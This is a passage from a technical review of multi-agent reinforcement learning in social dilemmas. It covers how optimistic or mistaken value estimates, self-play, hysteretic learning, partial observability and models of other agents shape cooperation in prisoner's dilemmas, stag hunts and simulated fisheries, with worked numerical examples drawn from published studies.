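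No published experiment seems to have tested for spontaneous coupling in deep networks, and there are reasons to expect either result. A network uses many of the same parameters for both actions, so training on one also shifts the estimate for the other, which might even out the updating speeds and weaken the effect. But deep Q-learners often train on stored experience, which could make an outdated estimate of cooperation's value last longer. Banchio and Mantegazza suggest that algorithms trained offline, on data collected beforehand, may be less prone to collusion because they don't generate correlated experience by learning against each other.

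Researchers could test this directly with fairly little compute by training memoryless deep Q-learners in the free-rider game and recording the gap between each agent's two estimates. If coupling persists, the gap should stay near zero while the agents mostly cooperate and rise to 2 − g once they receive counterfactual feedback.

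## Overoptimistic starting estimates and self-play

Coupled learners keep cooperating because they rarely gather the evidence that would correct their estimates. False estimates at the start of training can also lead to cooperation by causing agents to act in ways that make the estimates true. Bertrand and colleagues prove that this can happen when a Q-learner that remembers one round trains against a copy of itself.

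Both copies share a table of eight values, one for each action after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. At the start, defecting has the higher value after every outcome, so both copies defect. But the starting values for cooperating are too high for an agent whose partner always defects, and this excess is enough to move the pair to lasting cooperation. The evidence consists of theorems about the learning rule and simulations that check them.

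### From mutual defection to Pavlov

The paper's simulations use g = 1.8, a discount factor of 0.6 and a learning rate of 0.1. Defecting together forever is then worth 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5, and cooperating together forever is worth 3.6/(1 − 0.6) = 9. Suppose the table starts with these values:

- after mutual defection, 7 for defecting and 6 for cooperating
- after mutual cooperation, 8 for defecting and 7.5 for cooperating

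If the agents never explore, they begin by defecting and earn 2 a round, so the estimate of 7 sinks towards 5. After 17 rounds it is below 6, and the agent tries cooperating. Its partner uses the same table, so both cooperate in the same round and earn 3.6 each.

After that mutual cooperation, the estimate for defecting is still higher than the estimate for cooperating, 8 against 7.5, so both agents defect in the next round, cooperate in the one after, and keep alternating. Bertrand and colleagues call this rule lose-shift, under which an agent cooperates after mutual defection and defects after anything else. While the pair alternates, defecting after mutual cooperation is worth only 6.5, so its estimate falls from 8 and drops below 7.5 the third time they do it. The agents now cooperate after mutual cooperation as well, which makes their rule Pavlov. All this takes 23 rounds. The estimate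 for cooperating after mutual cooperation then climbs from 7.5 to 9, which is what the agents actually get.

The theorem requires the two estimates for cooperating to start within limits given by 2/(1 − γ), 2g/(1 − γ) − (2g − 2)/(1 − γ²) and 2g/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Here these limits are 5, 6.5 and 9.

| Value of cooperating after | Must start between | True value if the partner always defects | True value under Pavlov |
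|---|---|---|---|
| mutual defection | 5 and 6.5 | 4.8 | 9 |
| mutual cooperation | 6.5 and 9 | 4.8 | 9 |

The agents need the lower limit of 5 to get out of mutual defection. Their estimate for defecting cannot fall below 5, so if their estimate for cooperating starts lower than that, they never try cooperating. Starting the estimate for cooperating below 6.5 ensures that the first attempts at cooperation turn out better than expected and raise that estimate.

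The estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation has to start above 6.5. Otherwise, the estimate for defecting never falls below it, and the agents alternate forever, earning an average of 2.8 a round. It also has to start below 9 so that lasting cooperation doesn't return less than estimated, which could lead the agents to defect again. Finally, it must exceed the starting estimate for defecting after mutual defection. In the example, these two estimates are 7.5 and 7.

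The discount factor of 0.6 also exceeds the 0.125 that Pavlov needs to be self-consistent. (That threshold comes from the paper's Proposition 2.2. A later sentence gives a different fraction, which would come to 1.125. No discount factor can exceed that, so it is presumably a misprint.)

An agent with accurate estimates would fail the first condition. Against a partner that always defects, cooperating once and then defecting is worth 1.8 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.8, while always defecting is worth 5. An agent that starts with accurate estimates therefore defects forever, so in this setting accurate beliefs lead to the worse outcome for both players. To meet the condition, the agent must overestimate the value of cooperating by more than 0.2, the reward lost by cooperating alone for one round.

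The agent's starting estimate of 6 for cooperating after mutual defection is 1.2 above the true value if the partner's policy stays fixed. But the partner's policy changes whenever the agent's does, and once both follow lose-shift, this action is worth 7.5, which makes the starting estimate too low.

### Which errors remain

Once the pair has settled on Pavlov without exploring, it updates only the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation. In the example, that estimate ends up correct, but at least two others stay too low. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation stays at about 7.4, although defecting would be worth 3.8 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.36 × 9 = 8.24. The estimate for cooperating after mutual defection stays near 6.8, when it should be 9.

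These errors are harmless because the agents still correctly rank cooperating above defecting. If an agent tested defection and learned its true value of 8.24, it would still prefer cooperating, valued at 9. Pavlov pairs therefore need a false belief to start cooperating but not to continue, whereas spontaneous coupling ends once the agents learn that defecting gives a higher reward in each round.

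Other false starting estimates are never corrected. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes a single Q-learner in what amounts to a prisoner's dilemma with its own past, since its payoff depends on its previous action as well as its current one. When the learner began with one artificial memory of defecting and receiving −0.5, and was started as if it had just cooperated, it learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. In those runs its estimates for both actions hovered around −0.07, a tie like the one between coupled learners. Without this setup, it always learned to defect.

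### Exploration

Random moves can keep the agents from escaping mutual defection by lowering their optimistic estimates of cooperation before both cooperate at the same time. An agent that happens to cooperate while its partner defects gets a payoff of 1.8, which tends to lower its estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, a single round can change an estimate by at most 0.5, and a smaller learning rate reduces this limit in proportion.

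Bertrand and colleagues prove that if the exploration rate and the learning rate are both small enough, the agents leave mutual defection with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The number of rounds needed is proportional to 1/α, where α is the learning rate. This guarantee is weaker than the one without exploration because it ensures only that the agents reach either Pavlov or lose-shift, and a pair that follows lose-shift cooperates only about half the time.

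In the simulations, each combination of learning rate and exploration rate had 100 runs of 2,000 rounds. Cooperation was most common when both rates were low, and no pair cooperated when ε was 0.2. (Here ε is the chance of taking the action with the lower estimate, so 0.2 corresponds to 0.4 in Banchio and Mantegazza's notation.) Bertrand and colleagues explain the failure by saying that Pavlov is no longer self-consistent at that level. But the formula in their appendix gives the advantage of cooperating over defecting after mutual cooperation as

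2γ(1 − 2ε)(g − 1 − gε) − (2 − g)

With g = 1.8 and γ = 0.6, the advantage stays positive until ε reaches about 0.25. At ε = 0.2 it is 0.12, compared with 0.76 without exploration. Pavlov is therefore still a self-consistent policy, but the advantage is so small that ordinary fluctuations in the estimates could easily reverse it.

### Where the optimism comes from

The programmer can choose the starting values in a table, but in a deep network they depend on random initial weights and are hard to set directly. Bertrand and colleagues suggest first training the network against a partner that acts at random. Defecting is the best policy against such a partner, but the partner cooperates half the time, so both actions look much better than they would against a defector. With a discount factor of 0.6, defecting is worth 7.25 and cooperating is worth 7.05, after any outcome.

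These values break two of the theorem's conditions, since 7.05 is above 6.5 and 7.25 is above 7.05. Yet a table that starts with them reaches Pavlov in nine rounds under the update rule without exploration. So the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, even though the paper's simulations failed to reach Pavlov when the starting values broke a condition.

*Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) uses a similar starting point, setting each action's initial Q-value to its average payoff across the other player's possible actions. This could represent an algorithm whose owner knows the payoffs, or one that knows nothing and begins with a long period of exploration. In the free-rider game, the averages are 2.7 a round for cooperating and 2.9 for defecting, both well above the mutual-defection payoff of 2. The common practice of exploring heavily at first and less later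 tends to produce such optimistic estimates even if nobody sets them deliberately.

In the deep-learning test, Bertrand and colleagues used a small network with 32 hidden units. After pretraining against the random partner, it played against itself while exploration fell from 0.5 to 0.01. (The text gives a discount factor of 0.6 and 500 pretraining iterations, but the list of settings gives 0.8 and 600.) In five runs, the agents went from always defecting to Pavlov after about 6,000 iterations. They took a different route from the one in the theorem. They began cooperating after being the lone cooperator, then after mutual defection, and then after mutual cooperation, and finally they stopped cooperating after being the lone cooperator. The published results track the agents' actions but not their Q-values, so they don't show that inflated estimates led the agents to Pavlov.

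### What sharing a table does

Without exploration, two copies in the same position always choose the same action. The table therefore records only rounds in which both cooperate and get 3.6 or both defect and get 2, never those in which a lone defector gets 3.8 and a lone cooperator gets 1.8. In the recorded rounds, cooperating earns more than defecting, so there is no dilemma. Self-play in effect builds in the assumption that other agents resemble the learner, which is true during training.

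However, sharing a policy isn't enough to sustain cooperation once agents explore enough to learn about both actions. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) analyses a Q-learner without memory that plays an independent copy of its current policy and learns from large batches of experience. Each batch contains both actions, so the learner updates its value estimates for both together. Cooperation can then last only if it earns more reward than defection against a partner that mostly cooperates, which is possible in the Stag Hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Pavlov avoids this problem because agents using it remember the last round and respond to a defection by defecting.

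Now suppose that Alice and Bob have separate tables, and that Alice tries cooperating before Bob does. She gets 1.8 instead of 3.6. If she also values the position she ends up in at 6, her estimate for cooperating after mutual defection drops from 6 to 5.94. This is below her estimate for defecting, so she goes back to defecting. She will try again when her estimate for defecting has fallen further, but each failure makes her less optimistic about cooperating. Unless Bob happens to try at the same time while she is still optimistic enough to cooperate, they will remain in mutual defection.

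Separate learners can also reach Pavlov, but different factors determine whether they do. In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) studied two agents that each had their own table and random starting values, and learned with a close relative of Q-learning. When they removed the randomness from the learning process, the agents reached Pavlov from at most 40 to 50% of starting points. With the randomness restored, the figure rose to over 80%, probably because noise dislodges agents from the other policies more easily than from Pavlov. Agents that learned one round at a time took around a million rounds to reach Pavlov, and those that learned from batches took about a tenth as long. The discount factors were 0.98 and 0.99, much higher than the 0.6 in the self-play experiments.

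The starting estimates may stop mattering if the agents keep exploring. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, ran separate learners from ten different starts, including one with every estimate at its maximum and one with every estimate at its minimum. When the learning and exploration rates were high enough, generally 0.1 or more, all ten runs eventually divided their time between the main strategies in nearly the same way. At lower rates, the starting values still made a difference after 200 million rounds, so an initial error can last for the whole of a practical training run.

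When g = 1.8 and the exploration rate is 0.1, Meylahn and Schäfer's boundary for mostly cooperative play is a discount factor of about 0.31. The agents in Bertrand and colleagues' simulations have a discount factor of 0.6, so they would be above the boundary even with separate tables. The boundary is good at predicting when mutual defection stops dominating, but much less reliable at predicting that both agents will cooperate in most rounds.

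These results concern agents that learn values. Bertrand and colleagues leave policy-gradient methods, in which agents adjust their policies directly by following the gradient of their payoffs, to future work. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) notes that learning agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, including those that use policy-gradient methods, often end up not cooperating.

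Agents trained in self-play may also face unfamiliar opponents after training has stopped. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people could delegate pricing to an algorithm with a fixed Pavlov strategy, which it had learned by playing other algorithms. If both firms charged the competitive price in one round, the algorithm went back to the monopoly price in the next. The paper presents self-play as a way to get strategies that work well against many opponents, but notes that people rarely adopt Pavlov in similar games.

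In the free-rider game, a fixed Pavlov agent paired with a constant defector cooperates every other round. It earns an average of 1.9 a round, compared with the 2 it would get by always defecting, while its partner earns 2.9. At a discount factor of 0.6, its discounted return after mutual defection is about 4.7, compared with the 9 that cooperating was worth in training. The same estimate can therefore be wrong at the start of training, correct by the end, and wrong again with a new partner.

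### Optimism by design

Some algorithms make their agents optimistic throughout training. Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, raises estimates quickly and lowers them slowly. As in ordinary Q-learning, the agent computes the error δ = r + γ × max Q − Q(a). It then applies one of two learning rates, with α larger than β:

new Q(a) = Q(a) + α × δ if δ is positive
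new Q(a) = Q(a) + β × δ otherwise

The idea is that an agent can choose the best action and still get a poor result because its partner was exploring. *Likelihood Quantile Networks for Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the method as "injecting overestimation" into the values. If β equals α, it is ordinary Q-learning. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that as β approaches 0 and α approaches 1, it becomes distributed Q-learning, an older method that never lowers an estimate.

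Lenient learning ignores many bad outcomes at first and fewer as training goes on. When an outcome would lower an estimate, the agent draws a random number between 0 and 1 and makes the update only if it exceeds the current leniency. Leniency declines as the agent gains experience with that action in that situation. According to *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), this makes lenient learners robust to random rewards, while hysteretic learners still tend to drift towards poor policies when lucky outcomes mislead them. A version of hysteretic learning in *Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems Using Cognitive and Machine Models* (2023) also phases out the optimism by scheduling β to approach α.

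Researchers built these methods for teams whose members share the same reward. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023), which extends the idea to algorithms that adjust policies directly, also focuses mainly on fully cooperative tasks. Nobody in such a team gains by exploiting a partner, so it makes sense to treat a bad outcome as an accident, whereas in a social dilemma the partner may have caused it deliberately.

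The update rule shows how much this matters. Suppose Bob cooperates with a fixed probability p, only the current round counts, and the learning rates are small. Alice's hysteretic estimates then settle roughly where they would be if Bob cooperated with probability

αp / (αp + β(1 − p))

If α is ten times β and Bob cooperates in 10% of rounds, Alice values her actions as though he cooperated in 53%.

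This optimism can change what Alice does in the Stag Hunt, where the only reason to defect is fear that the other player will. An ordinary learner cooperates if Bob cooperates in more than half of the rounds, but a hysteretic learner with these learning rates cooperates if he does so in more than about 9% of them. If Bob is also learning and is equally optimistic, the two may reach mutual cooperation, the better outcome. But if he keeps cooperating in only 10% of rounds, Alice earns an average of 0.4 a round by cooperating, when she could have earned 1.2 by defecting.

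In the free-rider game, the same optimism does not increase cooperation, because the expected payoff from defecting is 2 − g higher than from cooperating, however often Alice expects Bob to cooperate. Compte's bonus works differently because it favours only the cooperative action.

This calculation assumes that Bob's behaviour doesn't change. When both agents learn, hysteresis could help or hinder cooperation. Failed attempts to cooperate would lower Alice's estimate for cooperating more slowly, giving Bob more time to join her. But her estimate for defecting would also fall more slowly, and that fall leads agents out of mutual defection in both spontaneous coupling and the self-play proof. There seems to be no published test of hysteretic or lenient learning in a standard social dilemma, so it isn't known which effect is stronger.

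## Wrong or missing information about the shared resource

In the free-rider game, the pool always grows by the same factor, so agents can learn the value of their actions without estimating that factor separately. A fishery is harder to learn about because its stock changes with every catch, and agents that misjudge how fast it regrows can destroy it before they learn of the mistake from their rewards. The evidence on such errors comes from a mathematical model of learning and from simulations, some of which are not social dilemmas.

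### What a fishing agent has to estimate

In the standard model of a renewable resource, called logistic growth, a stock of s fish grows in one season by

r × s × (1 − s/C)

Here r is the growth rate and C is the largest stock the water can hold. Growth is slow when there are few fish to breed or when the water is nearly full. With C = 100 and r = 0.8, growth peaks at 20 fish a season when the stock is 50. Alice and Bob can therefore each take 10 fish every season indefinitely.

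Suppose both fishers believe that the growth rate r is 0.96, which is 20% too high. They calculate that 24 fish a season is sustainable and take 12 each. The stock falls from 50 to 46 in the first season and to 42 in the second, and in the eighth season fewer than 7 fish are left to catch. An agent that learned only from its catches would have no warning, because it would catch 12 fish in each of the first seven seasons. The fishers earn more in those seasons than fishers with accurate beliefs, and they are still ahead in total when the stock collapses.

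If they instead believe that r is 0.64, which is 20% too low, they take 16 fish a season. The stock rises to about 72, and they lose 4 fish a season, a fifth of the possible catch. This is a much smaller loss than the collapse of the fishery that follows when they overestimate r by the same amount.

Errors about the size of the stock can do less damage. Suppose Alice and Bob know the growth rate and try to leave 50 fish in the water each season, but overcount the fish by 20%. The stock settles at about 38 and they catch 18.9 a season, only 5% below the maximum. The error has a limited effect because they catch less as the stock shrinks, which they would not do under a fixed quota.

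A fixed quota also creates a collapse point. If Alice and Bob take 15 fish a season, the stock settles at 75 and recovers from any drop that leaves more than 25 fish. Below 25, growth can't replace the catch, and the stock shrinks to nothing. Agents that learn from scratch have to find this threshold by experience, and they won't have found it if they have only fished near 75. Language models managing a simulated commons may already know about such thresholds from their training text.

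Accurate beliefs don't remove the dilemma either. Suppose the stock is 25 and next season is the last, when Alice and Bob will split whatever is there. Each extra fish Alice leaves in the water becomes 1.4 fish, of which she gets 0.7, so she does better to take it now. She would leave it only if she believed that the growth factor r was above 2. Overestimating growth can therefore either raise or lower her catch, since it makes a large catch look safe but also makes a fish left in the water look more valuable.

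### When seeing less helps

Agents often see only part of the state of their environment (partial observability). Barfuss and Mann (2022), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty using deterministic reinforcement learning*, studied how this affects a learning method related to Q-learning in which agents treat their observations as the true state. To remove chance from the learning process, they let each agent gather unlimited experience before each update. The update multiplies the probability of each action, given an observation, by exp(αβδ) and rescales the results to sum to 1, where δ is the average error in the action's estimated value, α is the learning rate, and β sets how strongly the agent favours the action that looks better.

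To work out the average rewards, the model needs the probability that the environment is in state s when an agent observes o. Bayes' rule gives it:

B(o, s) = O(s, o) × P(s) / Σ O(s′, o) × P(s′)

O(s, o) is the chance of observing o in state s, P(s) is how often the environment is in state s under the agents' current policies, and the sum runs over all states. Barfuss and Mann call B a belief, but the agents never compute it. The agents lack information about the state, but the beliefs implicit in their estimates are calibrated by construction, because B is the true frequency of each state given an observation.

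In one of the test games, each round is either a prisoner's dilemma or a Stag Hunt, with equal probability. In both, mutual cooperation gives each agent 5, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone cooperator loses 1. A lone defector gets 6 in the prisoner's dilemma but 2 in the Stag Hunt. Agents that can tell the games apart defect in the prisoner's dilemma and, from most starting policies, cooperate in the Stag Hunt, which gives each an average of 2.5 per round.

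Barfuss and Mann then gave agents wrong observations with some probability. A little noise reduced payoffs, because agents sometimes defected in a Stag Hunt that they mistook for a prisoner's dilemma. But above a critical level of noise, mutual cooperation after either observation became stable, and agents that reached it earned 5 a round.

The payoffs explain why. If the noise level is ν, an agent that observes a prisoner's dilemma is actually in one with probability 1 − ν. Against a partner that always cooperates, defecting earns an average of 6(1 − ν) + 2ν, which is less than the 5 from cooperating when ν is above one quarter. The learners' threshold can differ because they also explore. When observations carry no information, the agents in effect play the average of the two games, which is a Stag Hunt where a lone defector gets 4.

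Ignorance also has a drawback here, because the average game is riskier than the original Stag Hunt. Cooperating is the better choice in the original if the partner cooperates more than a quarter of the time, but in the average game that threshold rises to half. Some starting policies still led to mutual defection at high noise.

The benefit also depended on both agents being equally ignorant. When only one agent's observations were very noisy, that agent cooperated in every round and the informed agent exploited it in the prisoner's dilemma. Alice's average payoffs, assuming that the agents avoid permanent mutual defection, are:

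| | Bob can tell the games apart | Bob cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Alice can tell the games apart | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Alice cannot | 2 | 5 |

Alice and Bob each do better with information, whether or not the other has it, but both do better if neither has it than if both do. The choice of whether to look is therefore a prisoner's dilemma. Owners who could buy better sensors for their agents would buy them and end up with a payoff of 2.5. Barfuss and Mann conclude that an authority might have to control the flow of information for such ignorance to last.

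Partial observability could also trap a single agent in the worst possible outcome. In one task, an agent earned 1 for moving to the other of two places and lost 1 for staying where it was. With uninformative observations and little exploration, it alternated between always choosing left and always choosing right, losing 1 at nearly every step. Exploring more raised its average to zero, and remembering its last action let it earn the maximum of 1. The trap arises partly from assuming unlimited experience between updates, which makes the single reward the agent gets when it switches negligible.

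Barfuss and Mann's harvesting task also has only one agent, so it tests perception of a resource without conflict over it. The stock follows the logistic model with a growth rate of r = 0.8, and the agent takes a large harvest, a small one or none. Some agents saw every stock level separately, and others saw neighbouring levels as one. Most of the coarser views lowered rewards, but a few raised rewards by around 1% and sped up learning by around 10%. The agents that learned fastest all saw the two lowest stock levels as one but could tell the second from the third. The agents with higher rewards behaved as if they cared more about the future than their discount factor implied. Barfuss and Mann suggest that evolution may favour inaccurate models of the world, though a 1% gain in a simulated task is weak evidence for this.

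### When uncertainty removes cooperation

Uncertainty had the opposite effect in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024). Pairs of agents from a pool of ten played a public-goods game in which each agent held 4 coins and the multiplier varied between 0.5 and 3.5. When the multiplier is between 1 and 2, this is the free-rider game with larger stakes. Above 2, an agent earns more by cooperating whatever its partner does, and below 1, even joint cooperation loses money. The agents were small deep Q-networks trained for 10,000 epochs of 200 rounds each.

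In the uncertain version, each agent saw the multiplier plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2, with negative readings set to zero. The table gives average cooperation over 20 runs. The last column is a benchmark, calculated as how often an agent would cooperate if it used its noisy readings to maximize its own reward.

| True multiplier | No noise | Noise | Noise and reputation | Noise and intrinsic reward | Benchmark with noise |
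|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 9% | 22% | 31% | 23% |
| 1.0 | 2% | 12% | 25% | 36% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 16% | 33% | 45% | 40% |
| 3.5 | 98% | 40% | 65% | 78% | 77% |

Multipliers are spread evenly around 2, so an agent should cooperate whenever its reading is above 2. If the true multiplier is 3.5, this happens 77% of the time. Noise alone therefore explains a drop in cooperation from 98% to 77%, but cooperation fell to 40%. The agents defected much more often than their information justified, which looks like miscalibration. The averages don't show whether all the agents were too cautious or whether some never cooperated.

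One reason for the error may be that cooperating earned only slightly more than defecting. Even a reading of 3.5 implies an average multiplier of only about 2.3, at which the difference is half a coin. Payoffs in the game go as high as 14, so small errors in the Q-values could rank defecting above cooperating.

The fall in cooperation from 78% to 16% in the dilemma needs a different explanation, because a self-interested agent that knows the multiplier is 1.5 should defect, as tabular Q-learners in the same study did. Orzan and colleagues suggest that the deep networks may have carried over cooperation from games with high multipliers, which took up more of the training range than games with low ones. If so, the networks had accurate information about the multiplier but misjudged what it implied, and the noise removed the cooperation that this mistake had supported.

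Reputation recovered some of the loss. Agents saw whether their partner's reputation was good or bad, and earned a good one by cooperating with partners in good standing and defecting against the rest. Intrinsic rewards, for which Orzan and colleagues replaced 90% of each agent's reward with the payoff it would have received by playing against itself if the multiplier it saw had been correct, recovered more.

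Intrinsic rewards brought cooperation close to the benchmark, but probably because two errors partly cancelled out. The agents were too reluctant to cooperate, and imagining a partner that acts as they do favours cooperation even in a dilemma. The rewards also raised cooperation at a multiplier of 0.5, where cooperating reduces everyone's payoff. Each agent lost about 0.4 coins a round from this mistake, much less than the 3.8 it gained from the extra cooperation at a multiplier of 3.5.

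Orzan and colleagues also added agents with a fixed policy of following the reputation norm whenever the multiplier appeared to be at least 1. When these agents made up half the pool, cooperation reached 83% at a multiplier of 3.5, but it also rose to 34% at a multiplier of 0.5. The fixed agents misread a multiplier of 0.5 as at least 1 about 40% of the time. Combining the fixed agents with intrinsic rewards reduced cooperation at 0.5 to 15% and did not significantly change it at 3.5.

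Whether ignorance helps depends largely on how the agents would act if they were informed. In Barfuss and Mann's game, informed agents defect in half the rounds, while uninformed agents face an average game in which cooperation can last. In the public-goods game, informed agents cooperate when the multiplier is high, while uninformed agents face an average multiplier of 2, which gives them no reason to favour either action. If multipliers ranged from 1.5 to 3.5, the average would be 2.5, and a self-interested agent with no information would cooperate in every game, including the dilemmas.

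The two studies also use different learners. Barfuss and Mann's agents have unlimited experience, so their estimates correctly account for what they cannot see. Orzan and colleagues' agents have limited experience and small networks, so they make errors of their own in addition to lacking information.

### Hidden gifts

An agent can also misjudge a resource because it cannot see how much others take. Suppose Alice and Bob's stock is 50 and Bob takes 5 fish instead of his usual 10. The stock grows by 20, Alice takes 10 and the stock ends at 55. If Alice assumes Bob took 10, she mistakes the 5 fish he left for growth and concludes that the stock grew by 25 and that r is 1.0 instead of 0.8. She then thinks 25 fish a season is sustainable and raises her catch to half of that, 12.5.

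Malenfant and Richards (2026), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, built a simpler task around such unseen help. Two agents move around a grid, each seeing only the nine squares around it. Each has a door to unlock, but there is only one key. An agent that opens its own door gets 0.5, and if both doors open within 150 steps, each agent gets another 1. To earn that shared reward, the first agent to use the key must drop it for the other. An agent that finds the key cannot tell whether its partner left it there or nobody has touched it.

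Nine algorithms, each trained ten times on the task, all ended up opening both doors less often than agents that acted at random, which succeeded in at most a few percent of episodes. Several algorithms stopped dropping the key altogether. Telling agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help.

Adding each agent's last action to its observations helped one type of learner, a plain policy-gradient method. Together with the network's memory, this let an agent connect the shared reward with having dropped the key earlier. These agents succeeded far more often than random ones, but their results varied widely. The specialised multi-agent methods that received the same information still failed.

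Dropping the key is useful only if the partner picks it up and uses it, and the partner's policy changes during training. Malenfant and Richards derive an extra term for the policy-gradient update to account for this. The term divides the part of the gradient that comes from the shared reward by the average log-probability of the partner's action at the end of the episode. In a second version, called self-correction, an agent uses its own policy in place of its partner's. This version produced the most stable learning. A method that explicitly models how the partner learns reached a similar median success rate, but less reliably.

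Self-correction works only if the agent can separate the shared reward from its individual one. It also assumes, much as self-play does, that the partner resembles the learner, which is reasonable here because both agents have the same best policy. The task is fully cooperative, and an agent that has opened its door loses nothing by giving up the key, so the failures don't come from a temptation to keep it. In a fishery, where an agent that holds back catches less, agents would be tempted to take too much and would also have difficulty seeing who had left what.

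### A taboo on a harmless berry

Some rules treat a harmless resource as if it were harmful. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) found that such a rule can help a group learn. Eight agents at a time foraged for berries worth 4 points each. One kind was poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent ate it, other berries were worth only 1 point to that agent. Because the damage came so late, agents without rules never learned to avoid the poison.

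In a second condition, eating the poisonous berry marked an agent by changing the colour that other agents saw. Any agent could fire a beam that took 35 points from its target. An agent normally lost 20 points for firing, but gained 15 if it hit a marked agent. The agents learned to punish those who had eaten the poison, and the group learned from the immediate penalty to avoid it. A third condition added the same taboo on a harmless berry. Agents then learned to avoid the poison faster, and for part of the middle of training the group earned more in total, even after subtracting the points lost to the additional punishment.

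Köster and colleagues attribute the gain to practice. Two taboos produce more violations early on, so agents get more chances to learn to catch and punish violators. This skill is the same for both berries, and more reliable punishment makes each taboo easier to learn. Among the 15 populations with only the poison taboo, those that punished more in early training spent less time poisoned later (correlation −0.79). With both taboos, the correlation was −0.39, which was not statistically significant.

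These agents may avoid the harmless berry without falsely believing that it is bad for them. Köster and colleagues placed trained agents alone in an empty room with a single berry, where nobody could punish them. The agents still avoided the berry when it was the harmless one, giving up 4 points. But in the environment where they learned, eating it could lead to a 35-point punishment, so avoiding it was the right choice if punishment followed more than about 11% of the time (4/35).

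The probe can't distinguish a belief about the berry from an expectation of punishment, because a model-free agent's value estimate combines the two. The agents' running predictions of future reward could be used to test which it is. If an agent ate the harmless berry and then predicted lower rewards from later berries, as it should after real poison, that would suggest a false belief about the berry. If it predicted only a single loss, it would be expecting punishment.

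It seems more likely that the agents learned to expect punishment, since punishment was the only harm that ever followed from eating the berry. The group's gain comes from extra practice in enforcement, which the experimenters rewarded directly, and doesn't depend on anyone misjudging the berry. The study is therefore only weak evidence that false beliefs help groups. It also isn't evidence about overharvesting, because the berries were plentiful enough that agents didn't compete for them.

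### What learned world models represent

Most of these agents have no separate estimate of the resource that a researcher could inspect. Agents with a learned world model do, because they train a network to predict their next observations and use its predictions to choose actions. In *Understanding the World to Solve Social Dilemmas using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ríos, Quijano and Giraldo (2023) gave such models to two agents sharing a single patch of apples. Apples regrow faster when more of them remain nearby, and an empty patch never recovers. Each agent can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other.

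Over 2,000 episodes, agents trained with two model-free algorithms kept exhausting the patch. The agents with world models learned to stop at the last apple and wait for more to grow, and they collected more apples per agent. Equal training time may have favoured the agents with world models, since agents that learn from predicted experience often need less real experience. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the model-free agents would have kept failing with longer training.

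Ríos and colleagues had the models predict future states. In the predictions, patches that started with many apples still had many at the end, and sparse patches stayed sparse. The other agent often appeared as a blur across several squares, which the researchers interpret as uncertainty about where it would go. The models also predicted attacks on the other agent, so the harvest may have lasted partly because the agents kept each other away from the apples. Performance was measured as average apples per agent, which would not reveal this.

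These predictions show that the models had learned how the number of apples affects later growth, but not whether they had learned the correct rate. Ríos and colleagues judged the predictions by eye and did not compare them with the simulator's regrowth probabilities. A model could overestimate regrowth by 20% and produce the same pictures. Checking this would require generating a few thousand predictions from patches with zero, one, two or more apples and counting how often new apples appeared. Empty patches would matter most, because an agent whose model predicted regrowth there would have little reason to leave the last apple.

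## Wrong models of the other agents

The blurred predictions in the apple patch reflected uncertainty about the other agent, but an agent can also be confident in a wrong model. It may rely on an outdated model of its partner, misjudge how the partner learns, or treat a stranger as a copy of itself. Correcting such errors sometimes increases cooperation but sometimes destroys it. The evidence comes from simulations and mathematical theory, which mostly cover agents' actions and rewards rather than the accuracy of their predictions.

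### Partners who have since changed

Suppose Bob's cooperation rate falls by one percentage point a round, and Alice forecasts his next move by averaging his last 20 moves. Her evidence is about 10 rounds old on average, so her forecast is about 10 points too high. If his rate were rising at the same speed, her forecast would be about 10 points too low. Deep learners can lag much further behind, because a full store of 100,000 past steps, the default in Leibo and colleagues' experiments, contains experience that is 50,000 steps old on average.

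This lag makes Alice trust Bob too much while cooperation is breaking down and too little while it is recovering. In the Stag Hunt, she would keep cooperating for about ten rounds after Bob had become too unreliable, and keep defecting for about ten rounds after he had become reliable again.

More up-to-date predictions don't necessarily help. *Learning through probing* (Anastassacos and Musolesi, 2018) compared three kinds of learner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Players got 3 each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. Ordinary Q-learners did not separately predict what their partner would do. Hyper-Q learners used a second network, trained on recent play, to predict the partner's next move. Probing learners estimated how the partner's strategy would change as the partner learned from their actions.

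Predicting the next move helped against opponents that followed a fixed program. One such program, Prober, tests its opponent with a few opening moves, then either defects forever or plays tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. Over 100 rounds against Prober, Hyper-Q learners scored 305, ordinary Q-learners 167 and probing learners 155.

When learners of the same kind played each other, Hyper-Q learners settled on defection fastest. Ordinary Q-learners also ended up defecting every time. Anastassacos and Musolesi explain that as the agents explore less, each becomes more likely to defect, and the best reply to such a partner is to defect as well. They expect fresher data to speed this up but did not test it.

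Probing learners could cooperate if they gave enough weight to later rewards. Each agent had a trial version of itself, which played the partner's trial version over five learning updates. The agent then credited its initial action with all the rewards that followed, discounting them by a further factor of η for each update. The agents cooperated consistently when η was 0.99 and defected when it was 0.5 or below, with the switch at about 0.7.

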